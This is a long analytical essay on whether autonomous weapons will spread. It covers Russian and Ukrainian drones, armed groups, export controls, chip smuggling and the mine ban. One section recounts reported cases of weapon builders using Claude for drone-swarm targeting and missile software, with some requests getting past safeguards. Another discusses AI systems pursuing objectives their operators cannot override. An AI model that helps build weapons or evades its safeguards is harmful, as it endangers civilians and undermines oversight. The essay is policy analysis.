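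The effect of restraint depends on why Russia builds autonomous drones. If it built them mainly because Ukraine had them, a Ukrainian promise to stop might persuade Russia to stop too. If it builds them because of jamming, the promise would change nothing unless Ukraine also switched off its jammers, which it will not do. A treaty that bound both sides would face the same difficulty, since commanders would be reminded of what they had given up every time they lost a drone to jamming. In a war between well-equipped armies, Wallach's slope may therefore be steeper than he supposed, and restraint by a leading military would do less to flatten it.

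Autonomy itself is most likely to provoke more autonomy in air defence. The AI-equipped Molniyas are hard to detect and arrive in groups, so a defender has little time and many targets. Interceptor drones already account for nearly 30% of the aircraft Ukraine shoots down, and UNITED24 Media puts their success rate at up to 95% with AI assistance. Having a person approve each interception could become the slowest step. But large groups of simple drones flying to fixed coordinates would create the same pressure, so even here the number of attacking drones may matter more than their software. If both sides automated their responses, the encounters between untested systems that Sharkey fears would become more likely.

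Other countries may also imitate Russia and Ukraine later. The Small Wars Journal article argues that governments adapt without waiting for proof, so even a disputed report of a successful test can influence what they buy. It also argues that the first state to make autonomous killing normal will change what every other state expects, including those that would rather keep people involved.

The United States is already learning from Ukraine about drones in general. In July 2026 the two governments signed documents that let the United States receive Ukrainian drones for testing, and the Pentagon plans to order just under 200,000 small drones by February 2027 under a $1.1 billion programme. Learning from Ukraine reverses the order in Wallach's argument, where the leading military goes first and weaker states follow.

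Ukraine is becoming a supplier as well. Its government approved a system for controlled arms exports on 1 July 2026, and officials soon reported six agreements and interest from more than 20 other countries. If the drones it sells carry the computers and cameras needed for last-second guidance, buyers will also have much of the hardware needed for choosing targets. Buyers who don't face jamming might still use the guidance because it reduces the need to train pilots.

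### Why people still choose most targets

For now, most accounts from the front describe people making the decisions. *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, from Radio Europa Liberă, reports Ukrainian soldiers saying that humans still make the decision to attack. The Pulitzer Center reported that journalists from Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, spent two weeks with units in the Donbas region and became convinced that no drone works properly without a human. Bondar, who once worked at Ukraine's defence ministry, told Nover that she had heard much the same from contacts at the front (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). They found the articles about AI warfare flattering but said that "we're so far from real killer robots".

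Soldiers have some reason to say this regardless of what they actually do, because their government's stated policy requires it. But there are practical reasons to believe them. A drone that attacks everything it finds can be used only in areas where no friendly soldiers or civilians might be, and those areas change as the front line moves. Without video, a unit cannot tell whether it has destroyed a target or must attack again, so the Bakhmut unit had to send piloted drones afterwards. A pilot who recognizes a decoy can also switch to a better target, which software can do only if it has already been trained to tell decoys from real targets.

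These reasons would weaken as the software improved. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports developers' warnings that autonomous weapons are getting close, along with the officials' assurances. Disagreement within the Ukrainian armed forces may last longer. Fedorov wanted to use robots so that no people would have to be in the "kill zone" along the front, and his strategy caused conflict within the military command, according to razomua.media.

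UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The ministry's tests in Crimea do not necessarily break the rule, since a government can test weapons it does not yet allow its troops to use. But the ministry is developing the weapons it prohibits, so it probably expects to change the rule.

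Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the requirement may mean little even where soldiers obey it. He calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a system that is faster and seems more authoritative. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem. But with last-second guidance, the drone pilot chooses the truck and then lets the software steer, which is different from accepting a target the software has suggested.

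When Fedorov was minister of digital transformation, he told Resilience Media that his ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of front-line drones. If that happens, pilots could still pick every target. But each drone would carry a computer and camera that can recognise objects, and the army could let the drones choose targets by updating their software.

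## Armed groups and their drones

Skills that soldiers developed in Ukraine have already reached armed groups in West Africa. In April 2026 Malian separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate jointly attacked Mali's army and its Russian backers, and filmed small FPV drones diving at Russian targets. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurgents in the region use drones costing a few hundred dollars.

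Any promise to control robotic weapons is hardest to extend to armed groups. A state that buys a drone has a defence ministry to write rules for its use and diplomats to sign treaties, but many armed groups have neither. However, Wallach's argument is about autonomous weapons, and people fly nearly all the drones that armed groups use.

### From Hezbollah to the Sahel

Hezbollah, a Lebanese movement that Iran supports, has flown Iranian military drones since 2004, according to GCSP's *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018). The Islamic State relied on cheaper commercial models. It started buying drones in 2014 for scouting and propaganda films, and was attacking with them by 2016, according to Dass's *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2026). Ware's *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (2019) reports that the group's first successful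 drone attack killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq in 2016.

The biggest users since then include the resistance groups that took up arms after Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. They had no jets or helicopters, so they attached small explosives to drones made for photography and farming. According to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), these groups were responsible for more than 2,100 drone strike events in over 600 places by mid-2025. ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event, so the number of strikes was probably much higher.

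Criminal groups took up drones just as quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites CSIS figures in which drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The Colombian defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, more than twice ACLED's figure, so all such totals are rough.

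In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM made its first recorded drone attack in September 2023. It dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026, ACLED had recorded 187 JNIM drone attacks, or 235 including those of its separatist allies. Most of these probably happened in 2026, because ADF Magazine puts the 2025 total for all African insurgents at nearly 60, almost triple the 2024 total. The two counts may use different definitions, though.

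Worldwide, 469 armed groups had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, according to ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025). Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025, compared with an average of about 100 a year in the four years before that, by ACLED's figures, although ACLED calls the increase exponential. Fewer groups may be starting to use drones each year, even while experienced groups attack more often.

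It is also unclear where most of the attacks happen. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90% of armed groups' drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. Myanmar is outside that region, so its 2,100 events would be less than a tenth of a worldwide total of over 21,000. That is possible, but the two figures may cover different periods or count different things.

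### How armed groups get drones

Some groups have a state sponsor. Iran supplies drones to Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, according to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*. A sponsor can provide longer-range weapons than a group could easily build, but it may not control where those weapons go next. Dass reports that some Houthi weapons and expertise have leaked to al-Shabaab in Somalia and to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, despite both groups' ideological differences with the Houthis.

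Other groups buy civilian drones. The Islamic State's purchasing network stretched across Europe, the Middle East and Asia and used front companies as well as ordinary suppliers. In the Sahel, experts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that groups smuggle commercial models into the desert and convert them there.

Armed groups might also capture drones, but the clearest example of copying a captured drone comes from a state. The United States obtained an Iranian Shahed, reverse-engineered it and produced its own version. Kempkey and colleagues note analysts' fears that Iran could do the same with American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Most armed groups would struggle to copy such drones without a sponsor's engineers.

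Groups also learn from one another. Late in 2024 the Islamic State's leadership sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its West African branch to use drones. Drone specialists from that branch later went to the Sahel, where they may have helped another affiliate prepare its January 2026 attack on the airport in Niger's capital, Niamey.

States can spread know-how too, sometimes without meaning to. A spokesman for the Malian separatists said that Ukrainians gave them a 30-day drone course outside Mali in 2023, and that their drone unit first attacked Russian and Malian forces the following July. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Any such training came too late to explain the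 rise in drone use in Mexico, which had begun by 2021.

If the separatists' account is true, it is a good example of Wallach's second premise. Ukraine requires its soldiers to have a person verify each target, but this rule does not apply to anyone they train.

### People still fly them

The FPV drones that spread from Ukraine to the Sahel have remote pilots. Most of the resistance's drones in Myanmar evidently do too, since the army's jammers disable them by cutting the link to the operator.

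The nearest thing to an exception was in January 2018, when an unidentified Syrian rebel group attacked Russian bases with 13 homemade drones. Ware writes that satellite navigation guided them to a predetermined target. Since people had chosen the target, the drones were not autonomous weapons under the definition used by the Pentagon and the ICRC. The Islamic State also experimented with driverless car bombs, but a car that follows a route to a chosen building would not be an autonomous weapon under that definition either.

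An analyst named Lyammouri recently said that offline AI tools can help drones in the Sahel avoid detection and jamming, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* But a drone that avoids jamming does not necessarily choose its own target. He said armed groups also use the tools to write training material and press releases.

Armed groups' use of drones therefore confirms only part of Wallach's third premise. These groups can cheaply turn civilian drones into weapons, but there is no good evidence that they have added autonomy. They have had a reason to try, since jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, as it does for Russia and Ukraine. So far they seem to have preferred simpler remedies, such as the fibre-optic drones that Dass reports in the Sahel, which stay connected to the pilot by cable.

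FPV drones became common in Ukraine in 2023, and separatists in Mali were attacking with explosive drones by July 2024. If guidance software spreads the same way, armed groups elsewhere could have it soon after it becomes cheap and reliable in Ukraine.

Drones with a human pilot can also go out of control. On 22 November 2023, a resistance group in the Myanmar town of Muse was flying a drone with a bomb when an army jammer cut the connection. The drone crashed into a monastery, destroying it and injuring a novice monk. Neither side had chosen that target, and neither could control how the jammer and the drone would interact. Sharkey worries about this kind of encounter, although this one involved a simple drone and a single crash.

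### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

In *Power to the People* (2020), the American security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which governments can keep to themselves, from open ones, which anyone can buy and adapt. She sees the spread of drones as part of a longer pattern, in which open technologies tend to reach violent groups when they are cheap, simple, easy to carry and useful for many purposes.

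Cronin's first main example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction. Anarchists and revolutionaries soon adopted it, and by 1934 bombings had occurred in 52 countries. She found that attacks became more common as the price fell. Her second example is the Kalashnikov rifle, which the Soviet Union at first kept secret and later gave to allies and sympathetic fighters around the world. She links its spread to insurgents' greater success after 1945.

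The history does not prove that the weapons caused the violence. Anarchism was spreading at the same time as dynamite, and many post-war insurgents were fighting weakened colonial empires. The legal scholar Luigi Lonardo complained in his review of the book that Cronin implied the causal links without explaining them fully.

Even so, her examples make it more plausible that autonomous weapons will spread to armed groups, especially if the software becomes as easy to obtain as the drones. They give less support to the rest of Wallach's argument. People choose the targets of dynamite and rifles, so neither can show whether weapons that choose their own targets will behave unpredictably.

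The two weapons also spread differently. Dynamite was sold commercially, much like today's drones, while the Kalashnikov spread as far as it did largely because one government gave it away. When the Future of Life Institute warned of "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", it stressed that autonomous weapons would need no rare materials and would be cheap to mass-produce. But the rifle's history suggests that a few states' decisions about whom to arm could matter just as much.

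### Chertoff's export controls

Philip Chertoff wanted states to act before autonomous weapons reached armed groups. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he complained that governments had discussed these weapons almost entirely as something states would use. He thought armed groups would want them because they could help a weak group fight a strong army and because owning them would bring prestige. His examples of groups that had sought advanced weapons included Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made and used the nerve agent sarin in the 1990s.

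Chertoff proposed export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement under which about forty states coordinate their controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. This could make it harder for groups to obtain finished weapons such as the Harpy. It would do little about Iran, which is not a member, or about the skills that trainers pass on. Parts are even harder to control than finished weapons, because the same camera or small computer can go into a farm drone or a weapon.

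Yet Myanmar suggests that controls on civilian goods can have some effect. In September 2024 the junta asked China to block exports of drone parts to the resistance, and China also closed some border crossings. An expert told ACLED that the price of an agricultural drone had risen from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. A weaker currency and inflation also contributed. The controls probably had more effect because one neighbouring country made so many of the drones and parts. A group that can buy from several countries would be harder to restrict.

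### "Slaughterbots" nine years later

In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about what might happen if nobody controlled such weapons. A salesman presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. He boasts that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. The filmmakers showed the film at the UN talks in Geneva that month.

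Scharre replied a few weeks later that defenders could stop such drones with measures as simple as chicken wire. He also argued that a treaty would not prevent terrorists from making crude robotic weapons. Russell and three colleagues answered that autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker could launch as many as they could afford.

Some of the film now looks less far-fetched. Swiss government researchers tested a three-gram charge on a model of a head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. Attackers have also used cheap explosive drones against leaders, including Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in August 2018. Myanmar's resistance sent five during a visit by the army's deputy commander in April 2024.

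There is no reliable evidence that an armed group has used drones that hunt people by their faces, and armed groups' drone attacks have been far smaller than the film's. In November 2024, Myanmar's resistance attacked two military bases with 24 drones after nearly a year of planning, and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack. At an illustrative $500 each, $25 million would buy 50,000 drones, but a group that needed a pilot for every drone could not launch them all at once.

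Autonomy would remove that limit, so the film remains a fair warning about what could change. Jammers have succeeded in Myanmar, but they would offer little protection against the drones in the film, which do not need an operator's signal. Nets and interceptors might stop some of them, but defending every university and office in a city would be much harder than defending an army base.

### What holds armed groups back

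Ware predicted in 2019 that terrorists would get autonomous weapons by developing them, buying them or benefiting from leaks, and called the threat "imminent". Seven years later, the prediction has not clearly come true.

An armed group's ability to use drones depends partly on skill. The Islamic State recruited scientists and engineers, and it used its territory for workshops and supply routes. A group in hiding would find it difficult to do the same. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* also suggests that outside support, territory and technical knowledge influence what kinds of drones African groups obtain.

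Defences against drones are another obstacle. Myanmar's army has put jammers in almost all its major bases. One small resistance group in the Sagaing region returned to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to them, and the resistance's use of drones has fallen since late 2024. Meanwhile, the army has built up its own drone units, partly by copying its opponents' designs. In Falam, where the army kept its jammers on, the resistance exploited this by giving up on drones and capturing the base with small arms.

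Armed groups in the Sahel face weaker defences. Justyna Gudzowska, who directs the investigative organisation The Sentry, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the economics there favour the attacker. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, Allen (2026) likewise concludes that easier access to drones has given armed groups an advantage and urges African governments to build layered defences.

Simpler weapons may also be good enough for armed groups, leaving them little need for target-recognition software. In *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*, Serwat (2026) explains that reports conflict over whether the militants used drones at all or relied on mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Europol recorded 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings by terrorists in the European Union in 2024.

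Some groups hold back for political reasons. Those that depend on local people for recruits and money may avoid weapons likely to kill those people. Ware points out that terrorists rarely use some of the weapons within their reach, including chemical weapons, and he attributes this partly to stigma. Autonomous weapons might acquire a similar stigma, but he doubts that anyone should rely on that.

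### Chansoria's case for autonomous weapons

Monika Chansoria (2015), an Indian security scholar, argued that armed groups could be a reason to develop autonomous weapons. She pointed out that militants hide among civilians, cross borders easily and often deliberately kill innocent people, while ordinary armies struggle to stop them. She thought future weapons would deserve serious consideration if they could hit militants while sparing the people around them, but accepted that no such weapon existed. She favoured regulation over a ban.

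Heather Roff, another participant in the debate, objected that better technology would not guarantee that civilians were safe from attack. Chansoria (2015) conceded the point in *Autonomous weapons and the arduous search for civilian safety*, but said that civilians were already in danger without autonomous weapons. Terrorist violence had killed nearly 21,000 Indian civilians and security personnel since 1988. Santos (2015), in *Autonomous and unaccountable*, noted that everyone in the debate wanted regulation but nobody had said much about how to create it.

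Chansoria is right that a ban does harm if the weapons would have saved lives. But her example is particularly hard for autonomous weapons. They look for a target profile that a sensor can match, and militants who dress and behave like civilians do not have one. The software would need information about who people are and what they intend, which even experienced soldiers often lack.

She also assumed that the weapons' users would be responsible democracies. According to ACLED, armed groups and mobs accounted for 59% of civilian deaths from violence against civilians in 2025, which supports her concern. But governments' share of such attacks had risen from 20% in 2020 to 35%. By mid-2025, Myanmar's army had killed at least 191 people in drone strikes, including at least 158 civilians. A weapon that let such an army find its opponents more easily could put more civilians at risk.

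The argument works better for defensive weapons. Chansoria mentions the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Similar systems could protect towns from armed groups' drones without having to identify people. But, as in Ukraine, attacks by large numbers of simple drones would push governments to automate these defences further, even if the attackers never used autonomous drones.

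### Small wars, terrorism and loss of control

In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues questioned whether researchers should focus so heavily on AI in wars between great powers. They examined whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts involving smaller states or armed groups could also lead to catastrophe.

For terrorism, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm a successful one does. For example, if battlefield training raised the chance of success from 10% to 15% and nothing else changed, the expected harm would rise by half. They think this is the main effect of skills spreading from war zones. They also expect AI to help with planning, but note that attackers would still have to obtain materials and avoid detection.

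They conclude that additional conflicts of this kind are "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. This phrase means a chance of roughly 55% to 75% on the scale they borrow from British intelligence. That range is the chance of any increase in expected harm, and the increase could be small.

The evidence is strongest for the spread of human skills. Fighters and trainers move between conflicts, although some examples are modest. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 operators to the Syrian rebels who took Damascus in 2024, but those rebels had been making drones since 2019, and Ukraine's help played only a small part. Kempkey and colleagues have not seen advanced AI spread in the same way. They have moderate confidence in their conclusions about skills and planning, and low confidence that AI will help separate groups coordinate.

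Their argument about loss of control is weaker, and they call it the most speculative part of the paper. In their scenarios, an AI system pursues objectives that its operators cannot reliably predict, limit or override. This is narrower than Wallach's loss of control over the course of a war. A desperate government or armed group might deploy such a system too early, give it too much authority, or fail to notice when it misbehaves. The argument assumes that these users could get highly capable AI and would accept a less reliable system to gain speed or power. Commanders in danger might instead insist on weapons they trust.

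Their most useful point for Wallach's argument is that failures in a war zone may be hard to detect and stop. Outsiders may not know that a system has failed, or whether software or a person was responsible. Even if they find out, there may be nobody with the authority or safe access to inspect the system and switch it off. Satellite images and AI analysis could make failures easier to spot, but someone would still have to reach a machine in territory held by an armed group.

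## Building weapons with commercial AI and chips

Armed groups still rely on pilots to choose targets, perhaps because autonomy is too hard for them to build. Premise 3 of Wallach's argument is that others can add autonomy cheaply with civilian software and parts. If so, governments would struggle to contain autonomous weapons at their source, because students and start-ups buy the same products. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, described several groups that had used Claude to work on weapons.

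### The Russian drone swarm

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small team in Russia that set out to build a swarm of explosive FPV drones. Anthropic believes they were freelancers who did civilian and military work and had ties to a regional university. They claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology bodies, which Anthropic could not verify. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance work.

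The project began in mid-May 2026. The team used Claude to write and test software that would let the drones share information, recognise targets and steer into them. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, keep watching or return. It could select targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human in the loop, so a working version would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. It would be a clearer example of one than the Molniya drone that Russian operators sent to a particular petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

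The freelancers trained their recognition software on internet video of combat in Ukraine. They sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and listed Russian equipment as friendly. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians. Such software could misidentify targets, as even the Patriot's trained crews did when they shot down two friendly jets.

The team got as far as loading code onto real circuit boards and connecting small computers to a simulation. Anthropic describes no flight by an actual swarm. All the cases it published ended by August, so the team had at most three and a half months. Anthropic discovered the project through its own investigations into suspected weapons work, banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It has also introduced new classifiers, programs that detect and block requests related to weapons.

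### The missile builders in Yemen

Another group, in northern Yemen, was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects, one with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude in place of human software engineers, with one copy of the model writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic had blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and it eventually banned the accounts. By then the group had built a set of simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

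This case suggests that a group short of engineers can use a commercial AI model to do some of the engineering work. It is only indirect evidence for premise 3, because guided missiles are not necessarily autonomous weapons.

### How much the cases prove

Anthropic's report describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These cases cannot show how common such work is. Anthropic calls the examples in its report the most notable it found and says they "aren't typical misuse". It can also see only what people do with its own models, and it cannot count the users it failed to catch.

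It is also unclear how much Claude helped. The builders already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so they might have written similar software without it, though more slowly. There is no evidence that any of the software worked in the field.

Outsiders cannot verify most of this themselves. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) relies on the company's account of the swarm case and adds no independent confirmation. Anthropic benefits from looking vigilant, though it gains little by admitting that its product helped people design missiles.

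### What a company can see and stop

In the past, governments, UN panels and outside investigators usually uncovered weapons programmes, often by studying recovered hardware. Anthropic found the swarm while it was still being developed. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that AI companies are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies". This early discovery is the best evidence against the claim that nobody can control this technology at its source.

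But a ban does not delete code the builders have already saved, and other suppliers may be less strict. Basu reports a separate case in which Claude refused the most sensitive requests from researchers trying to alter a virus, and those requests went to a rival company's model with weaker safeguards.

Companies also have trouble telling weapons work from ordinary engineering. Software that keeps a camera pointed at a moving truck could help a film crew or an attack drone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use a model to write software for robots and 100 of them are building weapons. A classifier that catches 95% of the weapon builders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,100 people. Investigators would have to find the 95 weapon builders among them, and a stricter classifier would block more legitimate users, such as farmers and film-makers.

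### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model privately, and the developer can't see their requests or ban them. One of the Chinese users in Anthropic's report was building software to plan attacks on air defences. That user used Claude and also ran a model on an internal network.

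Russia already depends on such models. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, its developers rarely try to build large models from scratch. Instead, they adapt the Western models Llama and Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek.

Downloadable models are worse at this kind of engineering, but how much worse depends on the task. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well several models could write flight software for a simulated drone. In one test, the drone started a few hundred metres from a vehicle marked in the first camera image. In each trial, the model had twelve launches and could revise its code after each launch.

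| Simulated task | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 (downloadable) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Hit the same car at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| Drop a load within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 76% | 53% |

No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. In the tests with a marked vehicle, the researchers had already chosen the target, so those tests measured last-second guidance, not whether AI can write software that picks targets well.

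The simulation was much simpler than a battlefield, but the models also worked without human help, internet access or ready-made solutions. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as a minimum and warns that the gap between closed and downloadable models "should not be mistaken for safety". Anthropic sells a closed model, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of its downloadable competitors. Still, its reasoning is sound, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A downloadable model that matches today's best closed ones would give weapon builders the same help with no company monitoring how they used it.

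Even a ban on publishing large language models would have little effect on the drone's own software. Programs that recognise vehicles in pictures are far smaller, and researchers have shared them freely for years.

### American chips in Russian wreckage

A drone that picks its own targets needs a computer small enough to carry. Chips are physical objects made by relatively few companies, so they should be easier to control than software. Ukrainian military intelligence takes apart captured and crashed Russian weapons and publishes lists of the foreign parts. The lists had more than 5,350 components by January 2026, and CSIS identified 705 of them as drone parts that could support AI.

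| Type of part | Number found | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

American companies make about 56% of these parts, and Chinese companies less than 9%. This could give Washington some leverage. But CSIS counted parts by where their maker is headquartered, not by where Russia bought them. It also included every processor that could in theory run AI, and cautions that finding one in a drone does not prove the drone was autonomous.

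Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* quotes Ukrainian intelligence as finding that the "vast majority" of the parts in the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly chooses its own targets, came from China. This differs from the earlier finding, but the two are compatible because the V2U count included the engine, power supply and other parts unrelated to AI. The main computer was an American Nvidia Jetson Orin inside a Chinese-made case. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the computer's price as $249.

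CSIS thinks the V2U is probably a fully autonomous weapon that has been used in combat, partly because intercepted drones lacked the equipment an operator would need to control them. But Defence Blog reports that investigators found a modem in a V2U and that a pilot could fly it over a mobile network. Russia may have built more than one version. If CSIS is right about at least some of them, a computer sold to students is enough to run an autonomous weapon, although developing the software may have taken far more money and skill.

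### How the parts arrived

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022. The Jetson that Ukrainian intelligence found in a new Russian cruise missile went on sale a year later, so it must have come through someone else. Nvidia said that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that it cannot track its products after sale, according to OODA Loop. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor it caught breaking American export rules.

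UAS Vision's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Made Almost Entirely from Western Components* reports that trade records list 672 shipments of sanctioned parts from European manufacturers to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025. The parts passed through 178 intermediaries, mostly in China and Hong Kong, and there was no evidence that the manufacturers had broken sanctions. The intermediaries averaged fewer than four shipments each, so closing one would usually stop very little of the trade.

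Some of this trade is legal where it takes place. ICIJ (2026) notes that Hong Kong's government enforces only United Nations sanctions, and CSIS found that Indian companies could legally export restricted electronics to Russia. Other parts arrive inside finished Chinese devices, according to the Kyiv Independent. Viktor Winkler, a German sanctions expert, told DW that indirect shipments of German parts had declined since 2022 and that criminals increasingly used dummy companies in Germany to send them directly. If he is right, pressure on other countries would not address these direct shipments.

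The number of chips needed is also small. Russia was building about 3,000 of its version of the Shahed drone each month by the end of 2025. Putting a $249 Jetson in each would cost about $750,000 a month. Smugglers would charge more, but a government at war could probably pay several times the normal price.

### New controls on small computers

American officials are considering tighter export rules for the Jetson range but have not decided which models to include, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). On the same day, 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would expand its own restrictions and chip tracking (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026)).

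Tighter rules could still hurt Russia. Chinese companies are not among the leading suppliers of the processors that CSIS counted, so Russian engineers who lost access to Nvidia chips might have to use slower computers and rewrite their software. In Myanmar, restrictions on farm drones helped double the price the resistance paid for them.

The weak point of chip controls is enforcement. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), members of Congress questioned whether the government could enforce its existing controls on Nvidia's most advanced chips. They cited a company in Singapore that had bought more than $4.8 billion worth and was reportedly under investigation for sending some to China. If officials cannot reliably track purchases of that size, they are unlikely to track pocket-sized second-hand computers.

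The United States also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips over the internet in November 2026, but *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the measure as aimed at Chinese companies. The Russian freelancers had trained their software on a rented server, but a small recognition program may not need the most advanced chips.

### Catching builders without stopping them

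Controls at the source may be better at detecting weapon builders than at stopping them. Suppose a team tries five AI companies, and each has an 80% chance of catching it. The chance that at least one company misses the team is about 67%, so the team will probably get help somewhere. But the chance that at least one company catches it is more than 99.9%. Both figures assume that the companies' mistakes are independent, and the companies would not detect a team that used only downloaded models.

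A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Anthropic passed information about the Yemen group to governments and other companies. Police in a friendly country might arrest people who build such weapons, but Russia is unlikely to arrest freelancers who help its war effort. Ukraine could still use the warning to prepare its defences.

The evidence supports premise 3 fairly well for a state at war, which can buy the computers and adapt free software, but less well for small groups. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War argued that adding AI to drones was slow and expensive because it needed new algorithms, a lot of computing power and long testing. Commercial AI has since made the programming much easier, but a team still has to test whether its drone works outside a simulation.

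Russia does some of that testing in combat. CSIS found that Russia tends to let volunteers and civilian engineers try out new designs at the front, and pays to mass-produce the successful ones. It has kept refining its use of the V2U despite civilian casualties.

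## Landmines and chemical weapons: restraint after a weapon has spread

Export controls and AI companies' safeguards are meant to keep autonomous weapons from spreading, but neither fully succeeds. Governments have sometimes restrained weapons even after many states had them. In the late 1990s about 130 states held anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and armies had used poison gas since the First World War. Most states have since renounced both. This is hard to reconcile with the last step of Wallach's slope, where weapons spread so widely that nobody can govern them.

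Mines are an especially close comparison because the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. States have therefore already banned one kind of autonomous weapon, though the simplest.

### How the mine ban came about

In the mid-1990s governments tried to restrict mines through the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision, and achieved only modest limits. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how supporters of a ban then worked outside it. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and closed the meeting by inviting them to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Small and medium-sized countries worked on the treaty with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations that won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it took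 effect in March 1999.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they may not exempt themselves from any clause. The campaigners escaped the veto by leaving the CCW, but the strongest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, never joined the treaty.

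According to Global Rift, 94 treaty members have destroyed their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines in total, and 32 have cleared every known minefield. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen have done so or kept the option open in recent years. Even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using the mines for years. Stigma may explain this, though they also fought few wars in which minefields would have helped them.

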